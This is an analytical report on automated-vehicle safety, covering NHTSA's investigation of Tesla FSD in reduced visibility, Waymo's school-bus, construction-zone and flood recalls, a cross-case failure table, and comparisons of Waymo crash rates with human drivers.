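Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, detects the road ahead with cameras alone. Tesla's cars used to combine cameras with radar, which is unaffected by glare and works well in fog. In mid-2021 the company began moving to cameras only, and it developed a degradation detection system that is supposed to warn the driver when the camera images are too poor to rely on.

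NHTSA has not described the software in detail, but it has asked Tesla how many of the training examples showed fog, glare or dust, and at what threshold the software acts. These questions suggest a trained classifier that scores how degraded the images look and triggers a response above some cut-off. If the cut-off is low, drivers get warnings on hazy mornings when the cameras are working well enough, and they soon learn to ignore the warnings. The cameras can deteriorate badly before drivers are warned if the cut-off is high.

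A more basic difficulty is that the software has to judge the cameras from their own pictures. When fog hides a stopped truck, the picture looks much like one of an empty road. A second kind of sensor gives the software something to check against, because a radar echo that matches nothing in the picture is a sign that one of the two is wrong. Radar would not have been a complete answer, though, since the Tesla that hit a fire truck in Culver City in 2018 had both cameras and radar.

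NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. By the time it closed the evaluation on March 18, 2026, it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) states that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In crashes identified through Tesla's responses, the software had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

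On the same day, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2.4 million. An engineering analysis is required before the agency can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, but the upgrade is not a finding of a defect. The preliminary evaluation took 17 months, against a target of eight. If the engineering analysis meets its 18-month target, it will end in September 2027.

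Nine crashes is a small number for a fleet of that size, and it is probably an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is examining six more recent incidents and has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which the agency would need to calculate a crash rate.

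### Tesla's updates and public claims

Tesla started work on an update to the degradation detection system on June 28, 2024, one day after it filed its report on the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In March 2026 NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. When it opened the engineering analysis, NHTSA extended its concern to the system "both as originally deployed and later updated".

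Tesla sounded more confident in public on an April 2025 earnings call, where it said a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Even if this is right, the technique may do less for fog and dust, which scatter or block light before it reaches the camera.

On July 2, 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 numbered requests, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One of them asks which reduced-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise at all, which is the central question of the case. Several others concern design choices:

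- In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers' ability to respond.
- NHTSA asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether the system missed more real hazards as a result. Uber faced the same trade-off when it held back emergency braking in Tempe.
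- Tesla had earlier given the agency a document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA thinks it is particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system, and asks for the emails, test records and meeting notes behind it. The title is suggestive, but NHTSA has not described the contents, so it is not yet evidence that Tesla thought radar would have prevented these crashes.

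The letter also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. In one, responding to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". In another, Tesla said that FSD can drive in a whiteout. A driver who believes such claims has little reason to take over in fog, though NHTSA has not published evidence that any of the nine drivers had seen them.

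Tesla states in a website footnote that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. This supports the defence that a driver watching the road can see poor conditions without a warning, which is true of thick fog but less convincing for glare. A driver with sunglasses and a sun visor may see the road quite well while a camera behind the windscreen does not, and only a warning from the car would reveal the difference. NHTSA similarly suggests in its letter that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that it was up to them to intervene.

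Tesla's answers were due on August 12, but a memo from NHTSA (2026) shows that the agency extended the deadline to September 23 for the question about changes to reduce false detections. Tesla had said it needed the time to compile one part of its answer, the studies supporting the effectiveness of those changes. The memo appears to be the latest public document in the case.

### Why Waymo's cars drove past school buses

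American school buses flash red lights and swing out a folding stop sign, called a stop arm, while children get on and off. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. Waymo's cars usually stopped but did not reliably stay stopped.

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and away along its left side. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that the robotaxi passed close to children who were getting off. The agency learned of the incident from a media report. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had very likely occurred, and it opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17.

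There had been other violations. The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras, documented 19, and Atlanta's schools recorded six. In one Austin case, according to Claims Journal, a robotaxi stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

Waymo explained the failure in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had programmed its cars to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", including public and school buses. On August 20, 2025, it released software with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions, and most of the fleet was running it by mid-September. With the new method, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to let it through.

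The cars had detected the bus and begun to yield to it. A wrong prediction about the bus then triggered a rule for getting out of the way, which conflicted with the rule for staying put. Each rule is reasonable on its own, but the software gave the wrong one priority in a situation where the law allows no discretion.

Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if this behaviour was new in the autumn of 2025, the miles Waymo's cars had already driven could not have predicted it, because they were driven with different software. Waymo said in its filing that the behaviour was new. The fleet had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release that introduced the fault.

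Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known event, also on September 22. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. It filed the recall on December 10. The filing lists 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

The cars kept running near schools throughout those eight weeks. Education Week (2026) reported that school districts in both cities asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were being picked up and dropped off. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, emailed the company to ask whether it had stopped or planned to. When Waymo announced the recall, it said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman points out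 that Waymo had options short of suspending service, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using online bus-tracking apps to route around the buses.

### A wrong answer from remote assistance

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, almost two months after Waymo finished the update, an empty Waymo car was travelling east on East Oltorf Street in Austin. A school bus coming the other way had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. It was daylight, and the weather was clear. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the order of events:

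1. The Waymo car stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus, this time in the eastbound lane next to the Waymo car.
5. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same.

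Nobody was hurt. The preliminary report does not explain the agent's mistake, and the NTSB has not published what the agent could see or how long they had to look. Four vehicles had already passed the bus, which might have made its signals seem inactive. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because it asks both whether this is a school bus and whether its signals are on, and a single "no" does not show which part the agent was answering.

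This was probably a different failure from the one that led to Waymo's recall. In the earlier incidents, the software calculated that the car was in the way. Here the car stopped and requested help because the software's assessment was uncertain, as engineers would want. The update may therefore have completely corrected the original fault and still left the cars able to pass a school bus for a different reason.

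Koopman had argued that Cruise's robotaxi should have waited for remote assistance before moving off with a pedestrian underneath it. In Austin the car did wait, but the remote agent made things worse. A remote agent is a useful safeguard only if they can see the scene at least as well as the car can, and a person looking at a screen in another state may not be able to.

The agent's wrong "no" sent the car past a bus that was loading children, whereas a wrong "yes" would have kept an empty car waiting a little longer. Waymo could reduce this risk by requiring a second opinion before a car moves off from a possible school bus, or by keeping the car stopped as long as its own sensors detect flashing lights or a stop arm. Stopping can cause problems too. During a power cut in San Francisco, hundreds of Waymo's robotaxis stalled in junctions and blocked emergency vehicles, according to School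 Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*.

How often remote staff make such mistakes is unknown. The same article describes an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey, who asked Waymo, Tesla and other developers how often remote staff step in to help their vehicles. Every company refused to say. Markey also found that Waymo was the only company using remote staff overseas and that a substantial share of its remote workforce had no US driving licence. Both facts matter for work that involves interpreting American traffic law, though neither explains the Austin incident, in which the agent was in Michigan.

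### Whether the school bus remedy worked

The Austin district's count had risen from 19 to 23 by late January 2026, when the NTSB opened its investigation. NHTSA's recall query of November 2026 covers almost three quarters of the cars Waymo owns. The agency said that "a majority" of the incidents from its earlier evaluation happened after Waymo had finished the update.

NHTSA's statement that a majority of the incidents came after the remedy is not enough to tell whether the remedy failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total count is hidden, so "a majority" could mean a handful of incidents or dozens. The periods before and after the remedy also differ in length. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and the remedy had been in place for almost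 a year by the time of the query. If NHTSA's count runs up to the query and the rate of violations had never changed, about 85% of them would have come after the remedy. If the true figure was 60%, the rate would have fallen by nearly three quarters. But if the count stopped last winter, the same 60% would mean little or no improvement.

A lower rate would still not vindicate Waymo. The company described a fault in its filing and said that the update addressed it, so the cars should have more or less stopped passing school buses. NHTSA will try to establish what caused the later incidents. The cause could be the original fault, mistakes by remote staff like the one in January, or something else.

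Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires*). This is encouraging, because the company has changed its software again since the winter and the period includes the start of a new school year. But the period also includes the summer holidays, and a car is cited only if someone catches it. Koopman notes that most reports come from Austin because buses there have enforcement cameras, whereas reports from Atlanta depend on someone happening to see a violation.

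The lack of collisions is weak evidence of safety. School Bus Fleet cites a survey estimate of about 39.3 million illegal passes of school buses in a year, and nearly all of them end without anyone being hit. Even careless drivers would be expected to make a few dozen passes without a collision. Waymo also argued in its filing that its cars could detect and avoid people while driving past a bus. But no sensor on the car can detect a child who is hidden by the bus and about to run out from in front of it, and the rule against passing exists because of that danger.

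Human drivers often break this rule too, and five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin that morning. Waymo's safety board considered how often people do so before deciding on the recall, and the company maintains that its cars were already better than human drivers. Koopman roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse. Nobody has published the share of encounters with a stopped bus in which each kind of driver fails to stop, which would settle the question. Koopman also compares repeat offences, which does not require that figure. Only about 2% of the human drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras reoffend. Waymo's cars all run the same software, so in this respect the fleet is like a single driver who was caught around 20 times in one city. Koopman thinks a person with that record would probably have lost their licence.

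### Closed ramps and construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to EVwire. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a freeway construction zone, and on April 19 there were five more such events. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put new measures in place. On May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction lanes. The next day Waymo stopped all freeway driving but continued to operate on ordinary streets.

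Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists two causes, which may have occurred together. The software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, a car might enter a coned-off lane to avoid another hazard. As with the school buses, the software would have ranked two reasonable goals in the wrong order. The filing does not list an out-of-date map as a cause, although road works change roads faster than maps can be redrawn.

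The map may still have contributed. The Phoenix closures were planned, so someone could have marked them on the map before the cars set out, and Waymo later improved its process for identifying planned construction zones. But a map can only be a partial safeguard, because when the road no longer matches it, the car has to rely on the signs and cones in front of it.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo only outlined the remedy in its original filing, dated June 17. In the amended version, filed with NHTSA on July 2, Waymo said that the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. Waymo began returning cars to the freeways on June 25 and finished updating the fleet on June 29. Neither filing mentions a collision or includes test results for the remedy. The school bus case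 gives NHTSA good reason to request those results.

The slowing rule may be the most useful of these changes because it applies as soon as the system detects a possible construction zone, before confirming it. Slowing down gives the system more time to determine whether the car is in one.

### Detecting a condition and responding to it

The failures of Tesla's system and the Waymo cars in Phoenix were the hardest kind to guard against, because software that does not detect a problem will not request help. More remote staff would not have stopped the Phoenix cars at the ramp. Tesla's drivers got no useful warning because the degradation detection system identified the problem too late or not at all. In the school bus cases, the cars detected enough to stop, but then moved again at the wrong time.

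A smaller recall shows that correctly detecting a hazard may not be enough to avoid it. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the fault was that on faster roads the software could slow for a possible flood without stopping.

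Waymo had no software remedy ready for the flooding, so on the same day it narrowed the ODD, using weather controls and map changes to keep all 3,791 affected cars away from fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. Its withdrawal from the freeways in May was the same kind of measure. Such restrictions are crude and reduce the number of rides the company can offer, but they take effect at once and work even if the software cannot recognise the hazard. Waymo did not use such a restriction for school buses, although the hazard there follows a published timetable and the school districts had asked for one.

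Tesla would find this harder. Waymo owns its robotaxis and can keep them out of the fog, whereas Tesla would have to switch off a feature that its customers have paid for. Tesla has also argued since at least 2021 that the driver of a Level 2 car decides where to use the feature. But weather forecasts or reports of dust on the road could prompt a warning or a lower maximum speed, even when the car's cameras detect no problem.

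## Where the failures lay across the whole record

The table below sorts the cases from Williston to Katy by the part that failed. The letters show what kind of evidence supports each entry:

- F is a formal finding of cause, either an NTSB probable cause or contributing factor or the conclusion of a closed NHTSA investigation.
- C is the company's own account, from a recall filing or a report it commissioned.
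- P is a preliminary fact from an open investigation.
- R is a reading of the published evidence that no authority has adopted as a formal cause.
- A dash means that the evidence so far shows no clear failure.

| Case | Perception | Prediction or planning | Human supervision | ODD | Company | Regulator | Choice between victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | R | – | F | R | F | – | No |
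| Culver City, 2018 | R | – | F | – | F | – | No |
| Tempe, 2018 | R | R | F | – | F | F | No |
| Mountain View, 2018 | R | F | F | – | F | – | No |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | R | – | F | F | F | F | No |
| NHTSA's Autopilot review, 2021–24 | R | – | F | – | F | R | No |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | C | C | – | – | C | – | No |
| San Antonio, 2024 | F | R | F | R | R | R | No |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | R | R | F | R | F | R | No |
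| Tesla in poor visibility, 2024–26 | P | – | P | P | – | – | No |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | – | C | – | – | R | – | No |
| Waymo remote assistance, Austin, 2026 | – | – | P | – | – | – | No |
| Waymo on a flooded road, 2026 | – | C | – | – | – | – | No |
| Waymo in construction zones, 2026 | C | C | – | – | – | – | No |
| Katy, 2026 | – | – | P | – | – | – | No |

Some entries were hard to place. The NTSB attributed the steering error at Mountain View to "system limitations" without naming a stage, so it could belong under perception instead. The columns also overlap, because a company chooses its system's operational design domain and designs its driver monitoring. The last column is also an interpretation. No investigator formally asked whether a system had chosen between victims, but none of the published evidence describes a system doing so.

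### Several parts failing together

Twelve of the 15 rows have failures in at least two columns, and ten have them in three or more. The pattern of multiple failures does not depend on the R entries, since each of the seven crashes with a completed NTSB report has at least two formal entries. The three rows with a single entry all date from 2026. They may gain entries, because two of the investigations are still open and the third case is known only from a short recall filing.

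Perception failed in some way in all seven crashes, but the NTSB names an error by the driving software as a formal cause in only two. It names the human supervisor in all seven and the company's decisions or design in six. The NTSB seems to have treated many of the software's limits as given, then asked who had relied on it beyond them. That is sensible for preventing the next crash, but it means the formal causes (the F entries) don't reliably show how good the software was.

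The driverless cases differ in that four of the five have an entry under prediction or planning. Waymo's cars detected the school buses and the flooded road but responded wrongly. Prediction and planning failures may be the ones that remain when a car has good sensors and no inattentive driver, although most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

In the supervised cars, the failures were connected because each company designed one safeguard as if another would work. Uber held back emergency braking because a person was watching, then removed the second person from the car. Ford let its cruise control ignore stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph, while its camera registered a glance of 0.2 seconds as attention.

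To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that software misses a stopped car once in 1,000 encounters and that drivers are looking away 5% of the time. If the two are independent, both happen once in 20,000 encounters. But if the software's usual reliability leads drivers to look away half the time, both happen once in 2,000 encounters, ten times as often, even though the software is no worse.

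When one safeguard backs up another, a crash usually happens only if both fail. If Autopilot misses a truck but the driver notices and brakes, there is no crash to investigate. Crash files will therefore contain mostly joint failures, even if these are rare on the road. The table is good evidence of which combinations of failures can cause a crash, but it cannot show how often each safeguard fails or works.

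### Which crashes investigators choose

The NTSB picks severe or novel highway crashes to investigate. Carmakers reported roughly 2,900 crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025. Only two of them, the BlueCruise crashes, have a completed NTSB report in the table. All seven completed cases involved a car that a person was supposed to be supervising, so it is less surprising that the Board blamed a supervisor every time.

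More ordinary crashes are very different from these. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, a set of NHTSA slides (Espeland, 2026), counts 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. Despite the title, these crashes involved vehicles with Level 4 or 5 systems, not partial automation, and most had nobody supervising from inside. Among cars and other light vehicles, the share of crashes with no safety driver rose from 5% in 2021 to 89% in 2025.

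About 31% of the light-vehicle crashes were rear-end collisions, and another 21% were sideswipes between vehicles going the same way. In 94% of those sideswipes, the other vehicle struck the automated one, sometimes hitting a door a passenger had just opened. Only 10% were single-vehicle frontal impacts, mostly with stationary objects such as debris, chains and gate arms. Waymo reports that in 41% of its collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

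Espeland rightly makes no safety claims from these counts, since they don't include miles driven. The counts do show that anyone trying to reduce the number of robotaxi crashes would start with problems that are not in the table, such as passengers opening doors into traffic. The problems in the table would still come first for preventing deaths.

### Whether investigators find what they look for

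In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight manuals for accident investigators. Every manual assumes some model of how accidents happen. The researchers argued that investigators find the kinds of causes their model includes, and that organisations then fix those causes.

The Autopilot cases fit this argument. The NTSB listed NHTSA's inaction as a contributing factor in only the second of two similar Florida crashes, after NHTSA had rejected an NTSB recommendation. NHTSA found no defect in 2017 but found a critical safety gap in 2024, after it had begun to consider how people would predictably use the system. Tesla had changed the software in between, but the change in what NHTSA considered probably explains more of the difference.

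Uber's lack of a safety management system is another example. The NTSB looked for one because it knows such systems from aviation. Investigators who specialised in labour conditions might have written more about ten-hour shifts.

It is also hard to say how much a weak safety culture raises the risk, because investigators don't examine companies where nothing went wrong. In hindsight, 18 phone violations look like an obvious warning when a safety driver later killed someone while apparently watching television, but nobody knows how many other test companies had similar records and no fatal crash.

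However, the organisational findings rest on documents from before the crash, not just on hindsight. Uber's switch to one person per car is dated, the phone violations are in the company's disciplinary records, and there is video from the cabin. Investigators with a different model might have ignored these facts, but the facts would have been the same.

The findings also lead to changes that outsiders can check, by counting the people in a test car or looking through a company's records to see whether managers review the video. Engineers could test some of the technical findings too, as Uber did when it ran the Tempe sensor data through its newer software. Such checks confirm that a condition existed or that a company has corrected it, but they don't prove that the condition caused the crash. Readers can therefore be confident that the entries in the company column describe real failures,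 but less confident about how much each failure contributed.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Crash rates avoid the selection problem because they include every crash of a given kind, divided by the distance driven. The best independent figures come from IIHS, a research group funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

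Deciding which crashes to count was the hard part, because robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contact, whereas people generally report a crash to the police only if it hurts someone or does more than about $1,000 of damage. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were off public roads, involved no real crash, or happened with the automation off. Then they read the description of each remaining crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

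IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that this left 159 of 736 crashes across all companies. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars operating without a driver, over about 50 million miles. This matches the rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), compared with 4.06 for human drivers. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 203 crashes over the same distance.

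If the crashes were independent events and the human rate is exact, the 95% range for a count of 64 is about 49 to 82 crashes, or a rate 60% to 76% below the human one. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation of the result.

Waymo's researchers have made similar comparisons. The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) covered 56.7 million driverless miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction relative to the human benchmarks was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since extended this approach to 271.3 million miles on a public website, which it updates as new crash reports come in.

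| | IIHS: police-reportable crashes | Waymo: crashes with any injury | Waymo: serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021–2024 | Through June 2026 | Through June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | 271.3 million | 271.3 million |
| Waymo crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Human crashes per million miles | 4.06 | 3.77 | 0.21 |
| Difference | 68% lower | 82% lower | 95% lower |
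| Difference in San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower | 94% lower |

The two sources differ most in Austin, where IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, though from a small sample, while Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes. The gap in San Francisco is also wide. The sources don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and kinds of crash, but they also match human drivers to Waymo's cars in different ways. Waymo excludes human driving on freeways and gives more weight to crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This is a reasonable way to match exposure (the amount and kind of driving that could lead to a crash), because a taxi working in busy streets would look unfairly bad beside commuters in quiet suburbs. But it makes the human rate depend partly on the choice of model.

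Waymo also raises the human injury rate it uses for comparison, because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower, instead of 82%. IIHS compared Waymo's police-reportable crashes with the human crashes that police recorded. Since people don't report around half of all crashes, this comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage.

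Other differences favour Waymo. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless vehicles in crashes had no passenger, and so nobody inside to injure. Someone was hurt in 28% of the more severe driverless crashes and 66% of comparable crashes of human-driven cars. When Jang counted only driverless cars with a passenger, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty seats accounted for about 42% of the gap. Having fewer people in cars is a benefit if the trip was necessary, but it is not evidence of better driving.

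The written descriptions can also mislead, because the companies write them. Jang used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to code the descriptions and compared its answers with separate data fields in the same reports. In 18% of the crashes in which an airbag deployed, the description never mentioned the airbag, and the model judged the crash too minor to report to the police. In 26 crashes, the points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had hit the other vehicle, but the model agreed in only seven. A human coder might be less easily led by the wording, but one who relied on the descriptions alone would face the same omissions.

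The comparison also depends on the choice of human drivers. TechSpot notes that the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. That average is the right benchmark for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary trips, but it is too lenient for judging whether Waymo drives as well as an alert, sober person, which these studies don't settle.

Even with these reservations, Waymo's cars have very likely crashed less often than the human drivers around them. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often. The second figure is evidence against the suspicion that the cars avoid hitting others by braking so abruptly that they get hit from behind.

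None of this applies to other companies, because companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. Teoh and colleagues say the method will also become impractical as fleets grow, because researchers cannot keep reading every description by hand. Jang avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate, and found smaller shares of single-vehicle crashes and of turns across another vehicle's path. But a company's vehicles could have a reassuring mix of crashes and still crash far too often.

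### Why deaths are hard to compare

The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, a fleet would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, the distance Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. A fleet with no deaths over that distance could still plausibly have a true rate as high as 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost the same as the national average. Showing even a large improvement with confidence would take several times that distance.

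The national average is a poor comparison for Waymo because it includes rural roads and freeways, which have different speeds and dangers from the city streets where Waymo has done most of its driving. The count of deaths can also include crashes the robotaxi didn't cause, such as when a speeding car hits a stationary robotaxi.

Waymo therefore groups deaths with serious injuries. Its figures imply about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The gap is too wide to be due to chance, but with so few cases, small changes in the data matter. Waymo relies on police reports to identify serious injuries and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Five more serious cases would nearly triple Waymo's rate and reduce its improvement over human drivers from 95% to about 86%, which would still be impressive.

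### Missing and redacted reports

There is no reliable count of crashes involving partial automation. A carmaker may not find out that its own system was involved in a crash, as Ford's delays in learning of the BlueCruise crashes showed. NTSB investigators found that nine carmakers had each filed fewer than ten reports, although more than half of the 2023 models from a group of major carmakers, not including Tesla, could steer and control their speed.

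Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes through data that the cars sent automatically. Ford's cars also send data, but it doesn't include whether an airbag deployed. After the Philadelphia crash, the Ford automatically called emergency services, but the data it sent to the company did not show whether BlueCruise was on. Carmakers have to report the crashes they know about, so a company that collects less information has fewer to report.

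Even when companies report a crash, the report may lack key facts. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make carmakers record what their automated systems were doing and report the miles driven with those systems on. In 2024 NHTSA lengthened the period that crash recorders must cover from 5 seconds to 20, but did not require any data on automation. European rules already require recorders in new cars to capture the state of safety systems such as automatic emergency braking.

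Tesla files many crash reports, but the public can learn little from them. According to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla withholds the crash description in 99.9% of its reports as confidential business information. It also withholds the software version and whether the car was inside its ODD. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions.

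Lambert has tried to work around this by matching the remaining fields, such as the city, the time and the type of car, with local news of fatal crashes. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) counted 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal, and reported that the public had never connected those four with Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three other fatal crashes. The record monthly count is less informative than it sounds because, as Lambert acknowledges, Teslas probably drive more miles with such systems than cars of any other make.

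Two of the matched crashes involved Teslas that had stopped in live freeway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*). Other vehicles hit them, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla's reports confirm that driver assistance was engaged and that the cars were at 0 mph, but the redactions hide why they stopped.

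The software might have braked for something that wasn't there, which would put the crashes under perception in the table. But Tesla also designed Autopilot to slow to a stop in its lane when a driver ignores every warning, so the drivers might have fallen asleep or been ill, and the cars might have done what Tesla intended. In that case the crashes would belong under human supervision and raise the question of whether a freeway lane is a safe place to stop. Tesla may have a legitimate reason to keep some technical details from competitors, but without the description neither crash can go in any column.

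Unreported crashes make robotaxis look more dangerous than they are and partial automation look safer than it is. Human drivers report a smaller share of their crashes than robotaxi companies do, and most makers of partial automation miss some of the crashes involving their systems.

### How a low crash rate can coexist with serious failures

Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, welcomed the IIHS study. According to Smart Cities Dive, he argued that people should judge these technologies by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video" or an isolated incident. That is the right way to decide whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers overall, but a bad way to decide whether they have a dangerous fault that needs fixing.

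Part of the apparent conflict comes from grouping the companies together. The low crash rates are Waymo's, while every death in the table involved a Tesla, Uber or Ford vehicle. A driverless fleet's low crash rate is not evidence that systems relying on a driver to watch the road are safe.

Waymo's failures are also compatible with its low crash rate. Software can prevent most of the crashes that drunk or distracted people cause and still cause a few that a careful person would not. If ten of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study had come from one such new fault, the overall rate would still be 68% below the human one, and nobody could find the fault from the rate alone.

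Some dangerous behaviour, such as passing a stopped school bus, doesn't affect the injury crash rate unless the car hits someone. The rate is also an average over many miles, so it changes slowly after a software update. The software with Waymo's school bus fault was in wide use for about two months. The fleet was then driving some two million miles a week, so it covered around 17 million miles in that time, or 6% of the total through June 2026. If a faulty update had doubled the injury crash rate for those two months, Waymo's overall rate would have risen only from 0.67 to about 0.71 per million miles, still 81% below the human rate.

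## Did the dilemma debate misdirect safety attention?

None of the 15 cases in the cross-case table shows a car choosing between victims. The crash record bears directly on only one of the three complaints that critics make about crash dilemmas. The first is that cars don't face such dilemmas, and crashes can test that claim. The second is that a dilemma is the wrong model of the ethical problem even if one occasionally happens, and only argument can settle that. The third and most serious is that the debate took attention or money away from safety work. Proving this requires evidence of what people neglected because of the debate.

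### Do cars face crash dilemmas?

The headline of Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed* (2016) suggests that many engineers had dismissed the dilemma by then. On this view, a car that has to choose a victim has already made a mistake, such as going too fast.

*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) summarises a more precise version of the argument, by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A car is unlikely to be in a dilemma at speeds low enough for it to make a meaningful choice, and at higher speeds it is unlikely to have the control to choose. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* draws on vehicle dynamics, the study of how cars respond to braking and steering, and concludes that in all such cases the car should make the best emergency stop it can.

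A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows what a real emergency can look like. At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving at 17 mph near an elementary school. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road between it and the large SUV in front. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo car braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

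The published facts describe only braking, which endangered nobody in the queue and probably made the impact less severe. A philosopher could still turn this into a crash dilemma by asking whether the car should have swerved into the queue, where other children may have been sitting. The girl came from the car's left and had reached its right headlight, so she had almost crossed in front of it, and a slightly slower car might have missed her.

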